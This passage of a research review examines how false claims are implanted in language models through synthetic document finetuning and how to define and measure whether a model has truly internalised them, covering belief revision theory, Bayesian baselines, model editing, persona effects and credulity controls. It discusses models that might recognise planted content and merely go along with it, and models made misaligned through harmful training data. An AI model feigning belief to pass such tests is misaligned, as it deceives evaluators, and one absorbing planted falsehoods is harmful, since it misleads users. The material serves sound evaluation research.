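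In the "planted test" version, the note said that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had inserted the document to see whether a model would absorb false claims. The finetuning documents never mentioned this, so the models could only have learned it through the module. The models gave this explanation almost every time they were asked whether the content was real, and never in answer to neutral questions. This suggests that they had learned something about the claim's origin, not just a phrase to repeat.

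Penman also concludes that the framing persists when further training pushes the model back towards believing the claim. In the Sheeran and dentist runs, which lasted 656 steps, models trained without the module drifted towards believing the claim, while those trained with it soon began rejecting it and kept doing so. But the module remained active for every document about the claim. Only the ordinary texts bypassed it, and they gave the model no particular reason to believe the claim. Removing the module and continuing to train on the same documents would be a harder test of whether the framing survives in the weights alone.

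All the results come from LoRA adapters on one model with 8 billion weights. Each new framing, model or adapter design needs its own module. Penman also warns that the framing doesn't work if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the module. Yet the long runs worked with a learning rate ten times lower than that of the short runs, so it isn't clear when this problem arises.

### Why might a tag work when a warning fails?

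These results seem to conflict with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. It seems odd that warnings in plain English failed here, when their models made less use of definitions from an unreliable source that was marked only by a random string.

One possible explanation is that the tag helped the model predict other training text, while the warning did not. In the tag experiments, the reliable tag marked the definitions that helped the model answer the training questions. In the warning experiments, the documents go on to treat the claim as true, so learning the claim helps the model predict them. Learning that the claim is false helps it predict only the warning.

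Several results fit this explanation. The models treated the two tags alike when neither predicted the answers. Using the plain words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage, had only a limited effect. Context distillation and Goggles use answers whose wording depends on the claim being fictional. The same may be true of text about Hogwarts, since pretraining data presumably includes many articles about the author and the films that make sense only if the school is invented.

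None of these studies tests the explanation directly, and the experiments differ in other ways. A tag is a large part of a very short definition, whereas a warning may come before hundreds of words that contradict it, and Penman suggests that this difference in length could matter. SDF also repeats a claim in thousands of documents, while each alias had only one definition. The results also conflict less than they first appear to, because the gap on biographical questions was small and the models still learned a good deal from the unreliable source.

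Researchers could test the explanation by first training a model on documents with warnings, together with separate questions whose answers show that the documents are false. They could then train it on new documents with the same warnings but no questions. If the explanation is right, the model should believe the new claims less than a model whose earlier questions were unrelated to the warnings.

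### Measuring content and standing separately

A test of internalisation needs to distinguish knowing that a text makes a claim from treating the claim as true. This takes at least two questions, as the Sheeran example shows.

| What the model has learned | "In the story about Ed Sheeran at the 2024 Olympics, which event did he win?" | "Who won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics?" |
|---|---|---|
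| Nothing about the story | Doesn't know | Noah Lyles |
| The story as fiction | The men's 100 metres | Noah Lyles |
| The story as fact | The men's 100 metres | Ed Sheeran |

A model could give the same answer to the question about the story whether it takes the story for fact or fiction. If it names Lyles when asked about the race, it may have learned the story as fiction or not learned it at all. Penman's main score has the same ambiguity, because it counts any coherent answer that treats the content as false. The answers that mention Redwood Research are better evidence, since a model can give them only if it recognises the planted content.

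The wording of a question can also affect the result. If a user asks when the fictional dentist's practice opens and the model invents hours, Penman counts this as believing the story. But a model never trained on the story might also accept the question's premise, so researchers should ask the original model the same question.

A model that gives the true answer when asked may still be influenced by a false claim it was trained on. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then asked them yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. In each game, a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. With the smallest model, training on false capitals changed the choice from the true capital to the false one in 63 games. In 26 of these, the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly.

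## Why is there no agreed formal definition?

A formal definition of internalisation has to specify which questions are related to a claim, what the right answers would be if the claim were true, and how many of those answers a model must give. Researchers can settle these choices in a small artificial world. For claims about the real world, however, different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and philosophers who study how people should change their beliefs have not agreed on the right choices either.

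### What a definition has to fix

Let Q be a set of questions related to a claim, and let A(x) be the acceptable answers to question x in a world where the claim is true. The informal definition then becomes

(share of questions x in Q that the model answers with something in A(x)) ≥ τ,

where τ is the required level of agreement. The model must also score below τ before training, since otherwise it didn't get the claim from that training. The formula tells us nothing until somebody supplies Q, A and τ.

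Changing Q alone can reverse the verdict. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 knew that platypuses are mammals.

| Question | Answer | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Are platypuses mammals? | Yes | Yes |
| Do platypuses have hair or fur? | Yes | Yes |
| Do mammals lay eggs? | No | Yes, unless platypuses lay eggs |
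| Do platypuses lay eggs? | Yes | Yes, unless no mammal does |

The model passes on the first two questions, and it would still pass if only one of the egg questions were added. With both added, its answers contradict the claim, because an animal that lays eggs can't be a mammal if mammals don't lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't know the claim under a strict definition, which rules out any contradicting belief, but does know it under a looser one, which requires only probable agreement on relevant questions.

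The strict verdict seems harsh. People who know that platypuses lay eggs also say that mammals don't, meaning that mammals generally don't. The model might have answered yes if asked whether any mammal lays eggs.

Choosing τ is also a problem. One tradition in philosophy, named after John Locke, counts a claim as believed if its probability is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and a model gives a probability of 95% to each of three independent details from the cake documents: the 450°F oven, the frozen butter and the quarter cup of vanilla. By this definition, the model believes each detail but not all three together, because their joint probability is 0.95³, or about 86%. Beliefs defined by a threshold don't generally include everything that follows from them, and *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) works out the precise conditions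 under which they do.

### What else would be true?

To specify A(x), researchers have to work out what else would be true if the claim were true. Suppose cakes really are baked at 450°F. An ordinary sponge cake left in a 450°F oven for 40 minutes would burn if everything we know about batter stayed the same, but it would probably come out well if professional bakers still knew what they were doing. Both outcomes are compatible with the claim, but each requires rejecting a different piece of ordinary knowledge.

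Logicians and philosophers have studied this problem since the 1970s and 1980s under the name of belief revision. In the dominant theory, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, an agent's beliefs are a set K of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains how such an agent accepts a new claim p. It first removes enough beliefs that K no longer implies that p is false, then adds p and whatever now follows:

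K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The theory's postulates limit what the result can be. For example, the new set of beliefs must contain p, it must be consistent if p is, and logically equivalent claims must lead to the same result. But there is usually more than one way to remove enough beliefs, and the postulates don't determine which to choose. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power first, so a single fact would be given up before a law of nature. By that rule, the model should keep its beliefs about the chemistry of batter and conclude that a cake baked at 450°F burns. The SDF documents, however, describe professional bakers who routinely use 450°F, so a model that had learned them well would probably conclude that the cake bakes properly.

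Some of the postulates are disputed. Success, which requires the agent to always accept p, is the most controversial one for revision, because a sensible agent might find some claims too implausible to accept on any evidence. A related postulate, Recovery, requires an agent that drops a belief and then takes it back to regain everything it lost. Suppose somebody reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Recovery would bring back the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

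*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) applies this literature to language models. It lists 12 open problems with editing a fact in a model, and several of them arise for any claim researchers implant, whatever method they use.

The cake in the hot oven is a case of what they call the problem of many possible worlds. Their own example is a model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Nobody knows what probability the model should then give to Obama being American, so its answer can't be graded. Philosophers have proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but in many cases it isn't clear which world that is. The difficulty is greatest for the most radical claims, which are also the ones that most interest researchers who want to stress-test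 their methods. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it isn't clear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

SDF avoids part of this problem because the universe context describes one world in detail, and the researchers mark answers against it. The result concerns that world, but it doesn't settle the many questions that a description such as several paragraphs about baking leaves open.

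Even if everyone agrees on the world, the right conclusion from a claim still depends on what else an agent believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. If every raven so far has been black and the apple is the last unexamined object in the world, it proves the claim, but if billions of objects remain, it is almost no evidence. Two agents who disagree about how many objects remain can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

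Suppose a model is taught that cakes must be baked at 450°F. It should conclude that most people can't bake a cake at home if it thinks most home ovens stop at 400°F, but not if it thinks they reach 500°F. To judge the model's answer, a researcher needs to know what it believes about ovens. Hase and colleagues suggest finding out by prompting or probing, but those methods are themselves measures of belief, so a definition that relies on them is partly circular.

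They also point out that a bare claim lacks context. Researchers who train a model to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" don't tell it who made the claim, on what evidence, or in what conversation. Somebody may have moved the tower or built a copy, or every map of Seattle may have been wrong. Each possibility has different consequences, and a sensible agent might suspect a joke. Without a source, it is also unclear whether the model should accept the claim at all. We want models to accept corrections from their developers and resist falsehoods from untrustworthy users, but the usual tests of model editing don't distinguish these cases.

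### Putting a number on the right answer

Many consequences of a claim are only probable. Hase and colleagues imagine that biologists discover a new species and a model learns that it is a vertebrate. This should change the model's estimate of whether the species is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. Working that out takes expertise, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are bad at stating well-calibrated probabilities. Combining the experts' judgements doesn't solve the problem, because if half of them say 10% and half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

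Other claims are too vague to have definite consequences. One dataset that researchers have used for model editing labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, but it is unclear whether that includes someone who has $20 left at the end of the month, or $1,000. A model that disputes a question about such a case may be giving the best available answer.

Even if researchers agree on a number for confidence, a model can express it in two ways. It can express 80% confidence that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving that answer a probability of 80%, or by answering "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" every time. Suppose researchers want to raise its confidence to 95%. If they train the probability of the title up to 95%, the model may still say it is 80% sure. If they instead train it to always answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 95% sure of it", the probability of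 the title becomes 100%, which looks like too much confidence.

Hase and colleagues don't think researchers can just pick one of these channels, because nobody knows which one a given model uses. Training on human feedback encourages models to state their uncertainty in words, or not at all, and can make the underlying probabilities less accurate. A belief rate doesn't distinguish between the channels, so a model that always answered "450°F, but I'm only 60% sure" could get a belief rate of 100%.

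### Candidate one: logical closure

The most obvious way to avoid choosing questions is to include all of them. Fierro and colleagues formalise a strong notion of belief in this way. A model has this kind of belief in p if

- it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives,
- it also believes every q that follows from p, and
- it believes nothing that implies that p is false.

No real agent meets this standard. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out that under it, anybody who knew the axioms of arithmetic would also know every theorem that follows from them, which is absurd. Real agents can't even ensure that their beliefs are consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking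 them for consistency with a truth table would require 2¹⁴⁰ rows, or more than 10⁴². A computer that checked a billion billion rows a second would need tens of millions of billions of years.

A sensible agent would not try to trace every consequence of a new fact. Hase and colleagues note that people who see something puzzling think about it for a while and then get on with their lives, and that a model working on a task also has better uses for its computation.

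Logicians who use closed sets know that they are idealising. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the set as what a person is committed to believing, which is more than the person actually believes. On that reading, the theory works as an account of how people ought to reason, but it is less useful here because researchers want to know whether a model uses a claim. Whatever its commitments, a model that has never connected 450°F with the heat in a bakery kitchen doesn't use the claim there.

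Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, tested samples of the closure rather than all of it. They finetuned small models of about 100 million weights to answer questions or judge statements, then measured several kinds of consistency.

| Test | Example | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, ordinary questions | "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" | 69.5% |
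| Paraphrase, database entries | "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to" and "Mary Lowe Good has relation 'winner of' to" | 25.8% |
| Entailment | If a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain | 85.6% |
| Contrapositive | If a viper has no brain, it isn't a vertebrate | 16.5% |

The last two rows are logically the same inference, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on both. The gap suggests that the models had learned that vipers have brains and that vipers are vertebrates without connecting the two.

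The same paper proposes six measures for judging an update. Four were already in use: whether the model gives the new answer, whether it gives it for paraphrases, how many other answers stay the same, and how accuracy on other data changes. The paper adds accuracy on facts that the new answer entails and the share of answers that stay the same for unrelated questions about the same subject. Changing a single statement worked almost every time, but the models then got only 72% to 76% of the entailed facts right. Changing one database entry about a person, such as an award, also altered more than half of the model's answers to unrelated questions about that person, such as where she had studied.

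These measures make closure a matter of degree, but they again require choosing which questions to ask. Fierro and colleagues' looser definition has the same weakness because it covers only "relevant" consequences, and they don't say whether that means relevant to the claim or to some task.

Their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, suggests that the two fields would choose different definitions of knowledge. About half of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is true belief, and about half of the philosophers disagreed. The definition closest to how researchers test models was belief that helps to make correct predictions, which 60% of the philosophers rejected and which split the computer scientists. The survey didn't explain closure to the respondents, so it can't show what either group thinks of that requirement.

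### Candidate two: likeness to ordinary knowledge

Belief depth compares an implanted claim with knowledge from pretraining, which avoids the question of what an ideal agent would conclude. For example, if a model rarely connects real oven temperatures with kitchen safety, we should not expect it to make that connection with false ones.

This standard is fairer than closure, and it works well for the model with two laws of gravity, which used the false law in physics problems but rejected it under criticism. If the model used the true law in the same problems before the implant and defended it under criticism, then the implanted law is shallower than the one it replaced. Making this comparison doesn't require working out what the universe would be like with a different law of gravity.

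But ordinary knowledge is patchy. In the 2023 experiments of Hase and colleagues, models gave the same answer to a paraphrased question 92% of the time if their first answer was right, but only 61% of the time if it was wrong. Those models were tiny by current standards, but greater size may not be enough to fix this. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable, so that ability doesn't affect the score. Size alone didn't improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures. They conclude that consistent beliefs don't necessarily go with answers that look consistent on the surface.

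A patchy standard can give perverse results. Suppose researchers implant the cake claim in two models and compare it with real cooking facts of similar obscurity, with these made-up scores:

| | Uses real facts in related tasks | Uses the implanted claim in related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% |

If we judge internalisation by how closely a model's use of a claim resembles its use of ordinary knowledge, model B has fully internalised the claim and model A hasn't, although A acts on it twice as often. If developers later made B better at using what it knows, and its score on real facts rose to 95% while its score on the implanted claim stayed at 40%, the claim would no longer count as internalised, even though B treated it the same way as before.

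The comparison also depends on which facts represent ordinary knowledge. A model learns both the capital of France and the birthplace of a minor botanist in pretraining, but it recalls the capital far more reliably. Choosing facts of similar obscurity helps, but researchers must still decide what counts as similar for a claim that contradicts every cookbook. Likeness to ordinary knowledge therefore works best as a relative measure, reported with the two scores it compares. It can show that an implanted claim does as well as the model's other knowledge, but both may score poorly.

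### Candidate three: an ideal Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every claim and revises these probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence arrives. If the agent's starting beliefs and evidence are specified, every question has an exact right answer, even when that answer is a probability. Nobody can specify them for a model trained on much of the internet, so Hase and colleagues (2024) built a world small enough that they could.

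They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote them in an artificial language whose basic sentences have a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT School of Architecture". The world has 47,000 subjects, 20,000 objects and ten relations, which come in five pairs. In each pair, the value of one relation makes certain values of the other more likely.

| This property | affects this one |
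|---|---|
| Educated at | Occupation |
| Place of birth | Citizenship |
| Position | Sports team |
| Sport | Time zone |
| Type of thing | Country |

The corpus covers 100,000 true facts in 204 million tokens. Each fact appears in ten basic sentences. At least six give the true object and the rest may give a different one, so the evidence is noisy but a model can still learn the truth. Other sentences label the basic ones as true or false, or join them with "and", "or" and "not". About a fifth of the facts depend on another property of the same subject, and a model has to memorise the rest. The researchers trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus, and it learned more than 90% of the facts.

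They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object and adds one for each sentence it reads. With K possible objects,

P(object) = (1 + sentences giving that object) / (K + all sentences about that fact).

To predict a dependent property, such as an occupation, it averages over the possible schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school).

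The probabilities for each school come from everybody in the corpus who went there.

### One update, worked through

Suppose there are only three schools, and that of ten sentences about Arthur Green's education, eight name an architecture school, two name Yale and none names a school of government. The probabilities are then 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. Suppose also that 80% of people from the architecture school become architects, along with 30% from Yale and 10% from the school of government, and that everybody else becomes a politician. The probability that Green is an architect is

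(9 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) / 13 ≈ 63%.

The agent now learns that Green went to the school of government. How much this should change its mind depends on how many ordinary sentences the new information counts for.

| Weight of the new claim | P(school of government) | P(architect) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8% | 63% |
| 1 sentence | 14% | 59% |
| 227 sentences | 95% | 13% |
| 1,000 sentences | 99% | 11% |

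With a weight of 1, the agent should still think that Green is an architect, but with a weight of 227, it should be fairly sure that he is a politician. Hase and colleagues define two weights for their tests, either 1,000 or the smallest weight that brings the new claim to 95% probability. They use the second, which is 227 in this example, for all their published results. Choosing the weight adds context that the claim alone doesn't provide.

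### What the edited model got wrong

The researchers generated 5,000 test cases. For each, they edited one fact in the trained model with 40 small training steps, compared its answers with those of the updated Bayesian model, and undid the edit. In some cases, the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question. For example, a new school might make a different occupation most likely.

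| Question | All edits, before | All edits, after | Dependent answer should change, before | Dependent answer should change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Another property of the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same property of another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Another property of another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

The edits changed the targeted facts without affecting other subjects, but almost none of the related changes that should have followed did. In one case, the researchers edited where Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model also gave the new school a high probability after "Grace Stone Coates educated at", but the edit did not make it accept the sentence that labels the same fact as true.

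The model's probabilities were logically inconsistent even before the edits. The probability it gives an object should match the probability it gives to the word "true" after the full sentence, but the two differed by an average of 0.40 before the edits and 0.52 after. The errors for "not", "and" and "or" were between 0.21 and 0.34, and editing barely changed them. The tests for "and" and "or" assume that the two joined sentences are independent, which logic doesn't require, though the second sentence was chosen at random. This model's ordinary knowledge would therefore be a poor standard for judging anything implanted in it.

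The 1% is weaker evidence against the edited model than it seems, because it depends on the choice of Bayesian model. The corpus also contains ten sentences about each dependent fact, including Coates's occupation. The formula for the Bayesian model ignores those sentences and predicts her occupation only from her school. That is correct if the school determines the odds of each occupation and every sentence is an independent draw. But a Bayesian agent that treated her occupation as a settled fact, supported by ten pieces of evidence, would revise its prediction much less and agree with the edited model more often. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that there are many choices to make about which Bayesian model a language model should imitate.

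The artificial world removes most of the problems the researchers list. They know all the evidence, the starting beliefs and the dependencies, so every question has an exact answer and no expert has to label anything. But the setup doesn't closely resemble the models and claims that people care about. The language has no paraphrases, and the model can only complete sentences and is too small to have learned what "and" and "or" mean. A larger model might do better. The researchers also give the Bayesian model the dependencies between properties, which an agent in the real world would have to discover.

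The results also concern one editing method, which changes a few weights to make one sentence more likely. Hase and colleagues see little reason to think this amounts to rational revision, since neither pretraining nor later training teaches a model to revise its beliefs. They cite the finding that models make more use of definitions from a source that has proved reliable as one hint that models may have some ability to revise beliefs rationally.

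### Beyond the artificial world

The Bayesian standard is also hard to apply to an ordinary model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that comparing a model with a Bayesian agent means little unless the model's probabilities are coherent. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing in one conversation and a 50% chance of failing in another, no single set of beliefs fits both answers.

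A matching answer isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how much evidence supports the belief. Suppose two agents each start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. One then sees two successes in two trials, and the other sees 74 in 98. Both now give the next trial a 75% chance of success. If the next two trials fail, the first agent's estimate drops to 50% and the second's only to 74%.

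*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests whether language models keep track of this weight when the evidence is in their prompt. An ideal observer would give a list of 64 results and a summary of the same results equal weight. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters treated a summary as worth a few dozen results whether it reported 8 or 64. Models with 27 to 32 billion parameters sometimes gave a summary of 64 results up to five times the weight of the full list, and the largest models, with up to 397 billion, were no closer to the ideal. A definition based on Bayesian agreement would therefore have to test how a model responds to later evidence as well as what it answers now.

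The Bayesian standard has a deeper problem with false claims. An ideal agent that had read much of the internet and then 40,000 documents about 450°F cakes might well conclude that somebody was producing strange documents. A model that believed the documents would differ from the ideal agent but would still have internalised the claim. To use the standard for implanted claims, researchers have to compare the model with an agent that is required to accept the claim, as in the artificial world, and decide how firmly that agent must accept it.

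Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a much less demanding method. They infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The method works well for highly capable models and generally works better the more capable the model is. It doesn't require the model to be rational, and it could be used to define internalisation as an increase, through training, in the degree of belief that best predicts the model's answers. But somebody would still have to choose the prompts, and a model with two laws of gravity would have no single degree of belief to infer.

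### A formal definition of something else

One recent paper does define internalisation formally, but it means something different by the word. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, study how a model absorbs a slow procedure into its weights. Let h_θ be the function that a model with weights θ computes, and let P(h_θ) be the function computed by a procedure that uses this model, often many times over. A model of the same kind with different weights θ′ internalises the procedure if, for every input x,

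h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x), and

time to compute h_θ′(x) < time to compute P(h_θ)(x).

For example, a model may at first need to write out 25 steps of reasoning to solve a problem. If training changes its weights so that it immediately gives the same final answer, for every possible problem, it has internalised the reasoning. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned similarly, by training its network to match the moves that a slow search had found.

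In their experiments, small models kept a running total that resets to zero at some number n, as a clock does at 12. The models first learned to write down every intermediate total, and the researchers then removed these totals from the training examples a few at a time. Many models learned to give the final total directly with over 95% accuracy. But they were much less likely to succeed on number sequences drawn differently from those in training, so they hadn't internalised the procedure in the strict sense. The researchers also prove that this kind of training achieves exact agreement on every input for a simplified one-layer model on a different task, determining whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones.

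Tsilivis and colleagues also give a looser definition, which requires only that the fast and slow systems have nearly the same average error on some chosen distribution of inputs. This allows for imperfect training, but two systems could satisfy it while making mistakes on completely different inputs, for example if the fast one were wrong about every cake and the slow one about every bridge.

Neither definition mentions claims or truth. A model that learns to multiply large numbers in one step has absorbed a procedure without necessarily accepting any new claim about the world. A model that learns to pretend without first reasoning about how to do it also satisfies the definition.

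The two ideas overlap when the procedure is to put the claim in the prompt and run the original model. Exact agreement with the procedure's output is then the strictest version of matching the prompted model. However, the prompted model may itself only be going along with the claim.

The strict definition is formal because it specifies everything the earlier formula left open. The related questions are all possible inputs, the required agreement is total, and the right answer to any input is whatever the slow procedure produces, which researchers can find by running it. They have no such procedure for working out what happens to a sponge cake in a world where cakes are baked at 450°F.

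## Can a model pass the tests without believing the claim?

A model can pass the tests without believing the claim. It may be playing a character that believes it, or training may have made it readier to accept false claims of every kind. Researchers may also have rewarded it for the same answers they count as belief. A capable model might recognise a claim as planted and go along with it, although experiments so far have found little sign of this.

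### One speaker or many?

Language models learn from text by millions of authors who disagree. On one view, which Hase and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Jacob Andreas, a model therefore simulates speakers. It infers what kind of person would have written the text so far and continues as that person would. On this view, beliefs belong to the simulated speakers, and the model has no single set of its own.

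If this is right, finetuning a model on a false claim may change the beliefs of some of its speakers but not others. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits may fail to carry over to new contexts because a new context leads the model to write as a different speaker. The model with two laws of gravity would fit this account if it solved problems as one kind of speaker and criticised texts as another.

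The reply is that after pretraining, developers reward the model for true and consistent answers, whichever author it might otherwise imitate. Hofweber and colleagues argued in 2024 that such training is enough to give a model beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues, who include Hofweber, accept that it could, but point out that nobody knows how far current training has moved models from simulating authors to holding beliefs. When an implanted claim fails to spread, the method may be at fault, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may still be modelling its training text.

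*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a 2026 research post, describes an attempt to test the simulator view. The researchers used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B that Qwen3 holds a false belief. In one case, the documents said Qwen3 wrongly denies that lipoic acid helps a certain enzyme work. A model that only simulates an assistant called Qwen3 should repeat the error when it plays that assistant, whereas a model that is the assistant has no reason to, because it has also learned the truth.

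The model asserted the false claim more often when its system prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude or was missing, and most often when told to role-play Qwen3. The effect was much weaker for errors that could hurt a user, such as a false belief about when a toxic gas forms. It also varied between harmless claims. After training on the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the model repeated it just as often when called Claude as when called Qwen3. The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves to some extent like a predictor of Qwen3, but mostly like Qwen3 itself. They note that the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate what it had learned about Qwen3.

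Even a moderate effect matters for measuring belief, because most tests use only one system prompt. Repeating the questions under several different names for the model would show whether it holds the claim generally or only when playing one character.

### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for signs of belief in models that were certainly playing a character. They used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five of them typical people of some period. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have accepted and compared them with 120 falsehoods on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but not that the Sun orbits the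 Earth.

They gave the models their personas in four ways:

- a detailed system prompt
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt
- finetuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model towards a written description of the character and then on the character's reflections about itself

For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly on many topics after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice.

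A truth probe measured the internal change. To compare models, the researchers rescaled each probe's reading s so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1:

s = (reading − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

The lift is the trained model's s for a false claim minus the original model's s for the same claim. In the behavioural tests, the researchers wrote the false claim into the conversation as if the model had just said it. They then either told the model that many experts disagreed and asked if it was sure, or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

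| Training | False claims tested | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | The persona's outdated beliefs | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | The persona's outdated beliefs | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Mostly harmful falsehoods | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The finetuned models gave their persona's name and background correctly in 98% of answers, but they rarely defended its outdated beliefs. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model playing Darwin withdraws the claim about the aether, saying he is no physicist. The real Darwin might have said the same, so a retraction in character doesn't prove disbelief. But modesty can't explain the whole pattern, because these models defended 65% of the persona's beliefs that are still considered true.

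Open Character Training is the more troubling case for anyone relying on behaviour alone. Models trained this way defended their false claims about as often as the misaligned models did, but with less than half the internal shift. Some evidence suggests that they adopted more than a manner of speaking. Someone with a Victorian view of the world should also doubt later discoveries, and these models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

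The probe results are less clear than the table suggests. The outdated beliefs scored 0.43 after ordinary finetuning, but training added only 0.05 of that. The original model therefore already scored them at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood. The probe may be responding partly to how plausible a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. The misaligned models were also tested on different claims, and their lift covers only the two categories that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible. Within the finetuned personas, probe scores were only loosely related to whether the models defended a claim. The models defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above the probe average and 7% of those one standard deviation below it.

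*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) reports that a two-sentence system prompt gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B a persona at least as deep as finetuning did. A commenter doubted this, citing work in which prompting and finetuning gave very different results on adversarial prompts. If the result holds, a model can take on a deep persona without any change to its weights, so a high depth score is poor evidence of internalisation.

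The most direct control is to tell an unmodified model to pretend that the claim is true and give it the same tests. When Slocum and colleagues did this, the pretending model did well on open questions and two-option questions. Its score fell sharply once they also told it to scrutinise its beliefs, whereas the SDF models' scores fell only slightly. In the honey experiment, however, the pretending model still scored almost 100% after a warning that it had been finetuned on something false. The wording may explain the difference, because Slocum and colleagues also told the model to answer according to what it actually believes, which cancels the instruction to pretend.

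This control catches pretence that depends on an instruction, but it may miss a role the model learned in training, because there is no instruction to cancel. A claim that would be harmful to act on might work better, because a model that is only acting as if the claim were true may stop when doing so would cause harm. The weaker effect of harmful errors on Qwen3-32B is consistent with this. But a model that rejects a harmful claim may not have learned it, so researchers would first need to check that it accepts the claim in harmless contexts.

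### General credulity

A model may also endorse an implanted claim because training has damaged its ability to reject false claims in general. Sutradhar and Roger checked for this with a test that Nutter and colleagues introduced in 2026. It asks whether some entity e is real or fictional, begins the answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

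Sutradhar and Roger averaged this over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. They paired each of 24 invented entities with a real one of the same type, such as the made-up Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The score, called reality separation, is the average p(e) for the real entities minus the average for the fictional ones. A model that tells them apart perfectly scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart scores 0.

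| Model | Separation, invented entities | Separation, famous fictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Per-claim SDF, average of 25 models | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.842 | 0.985 |

The SDF models were no less confident about real things than the original model. Their drop in performance on the invented set came entirely from accepting inventions as real, and each had trained on documents about only one false claim. In the Qwen3-32B experiments, after SDF on a new fact, the model also became more confident about other facts it had not yet trained on, but no more accurate.

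The test turns off the model's reasoning and reads the probability of a single word, so a model that leans towards "real" might still correct itself if it could reason first. It also covers whether things exist, which isn't quite the same as whether claims are true. But many implanted claims depend on invented people and discoveries, such as Dr Marconi and her Fibonacci traders, and a credulous model would accept these more easily.

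Researchers can correct for credulity by also testing the model on similar false claims that it never trained on. If T is the belief rate for the implanted claim and C is the rate for these control claims, the effect specific to the implanted claim is

(T after − T before) − (C after − C before).

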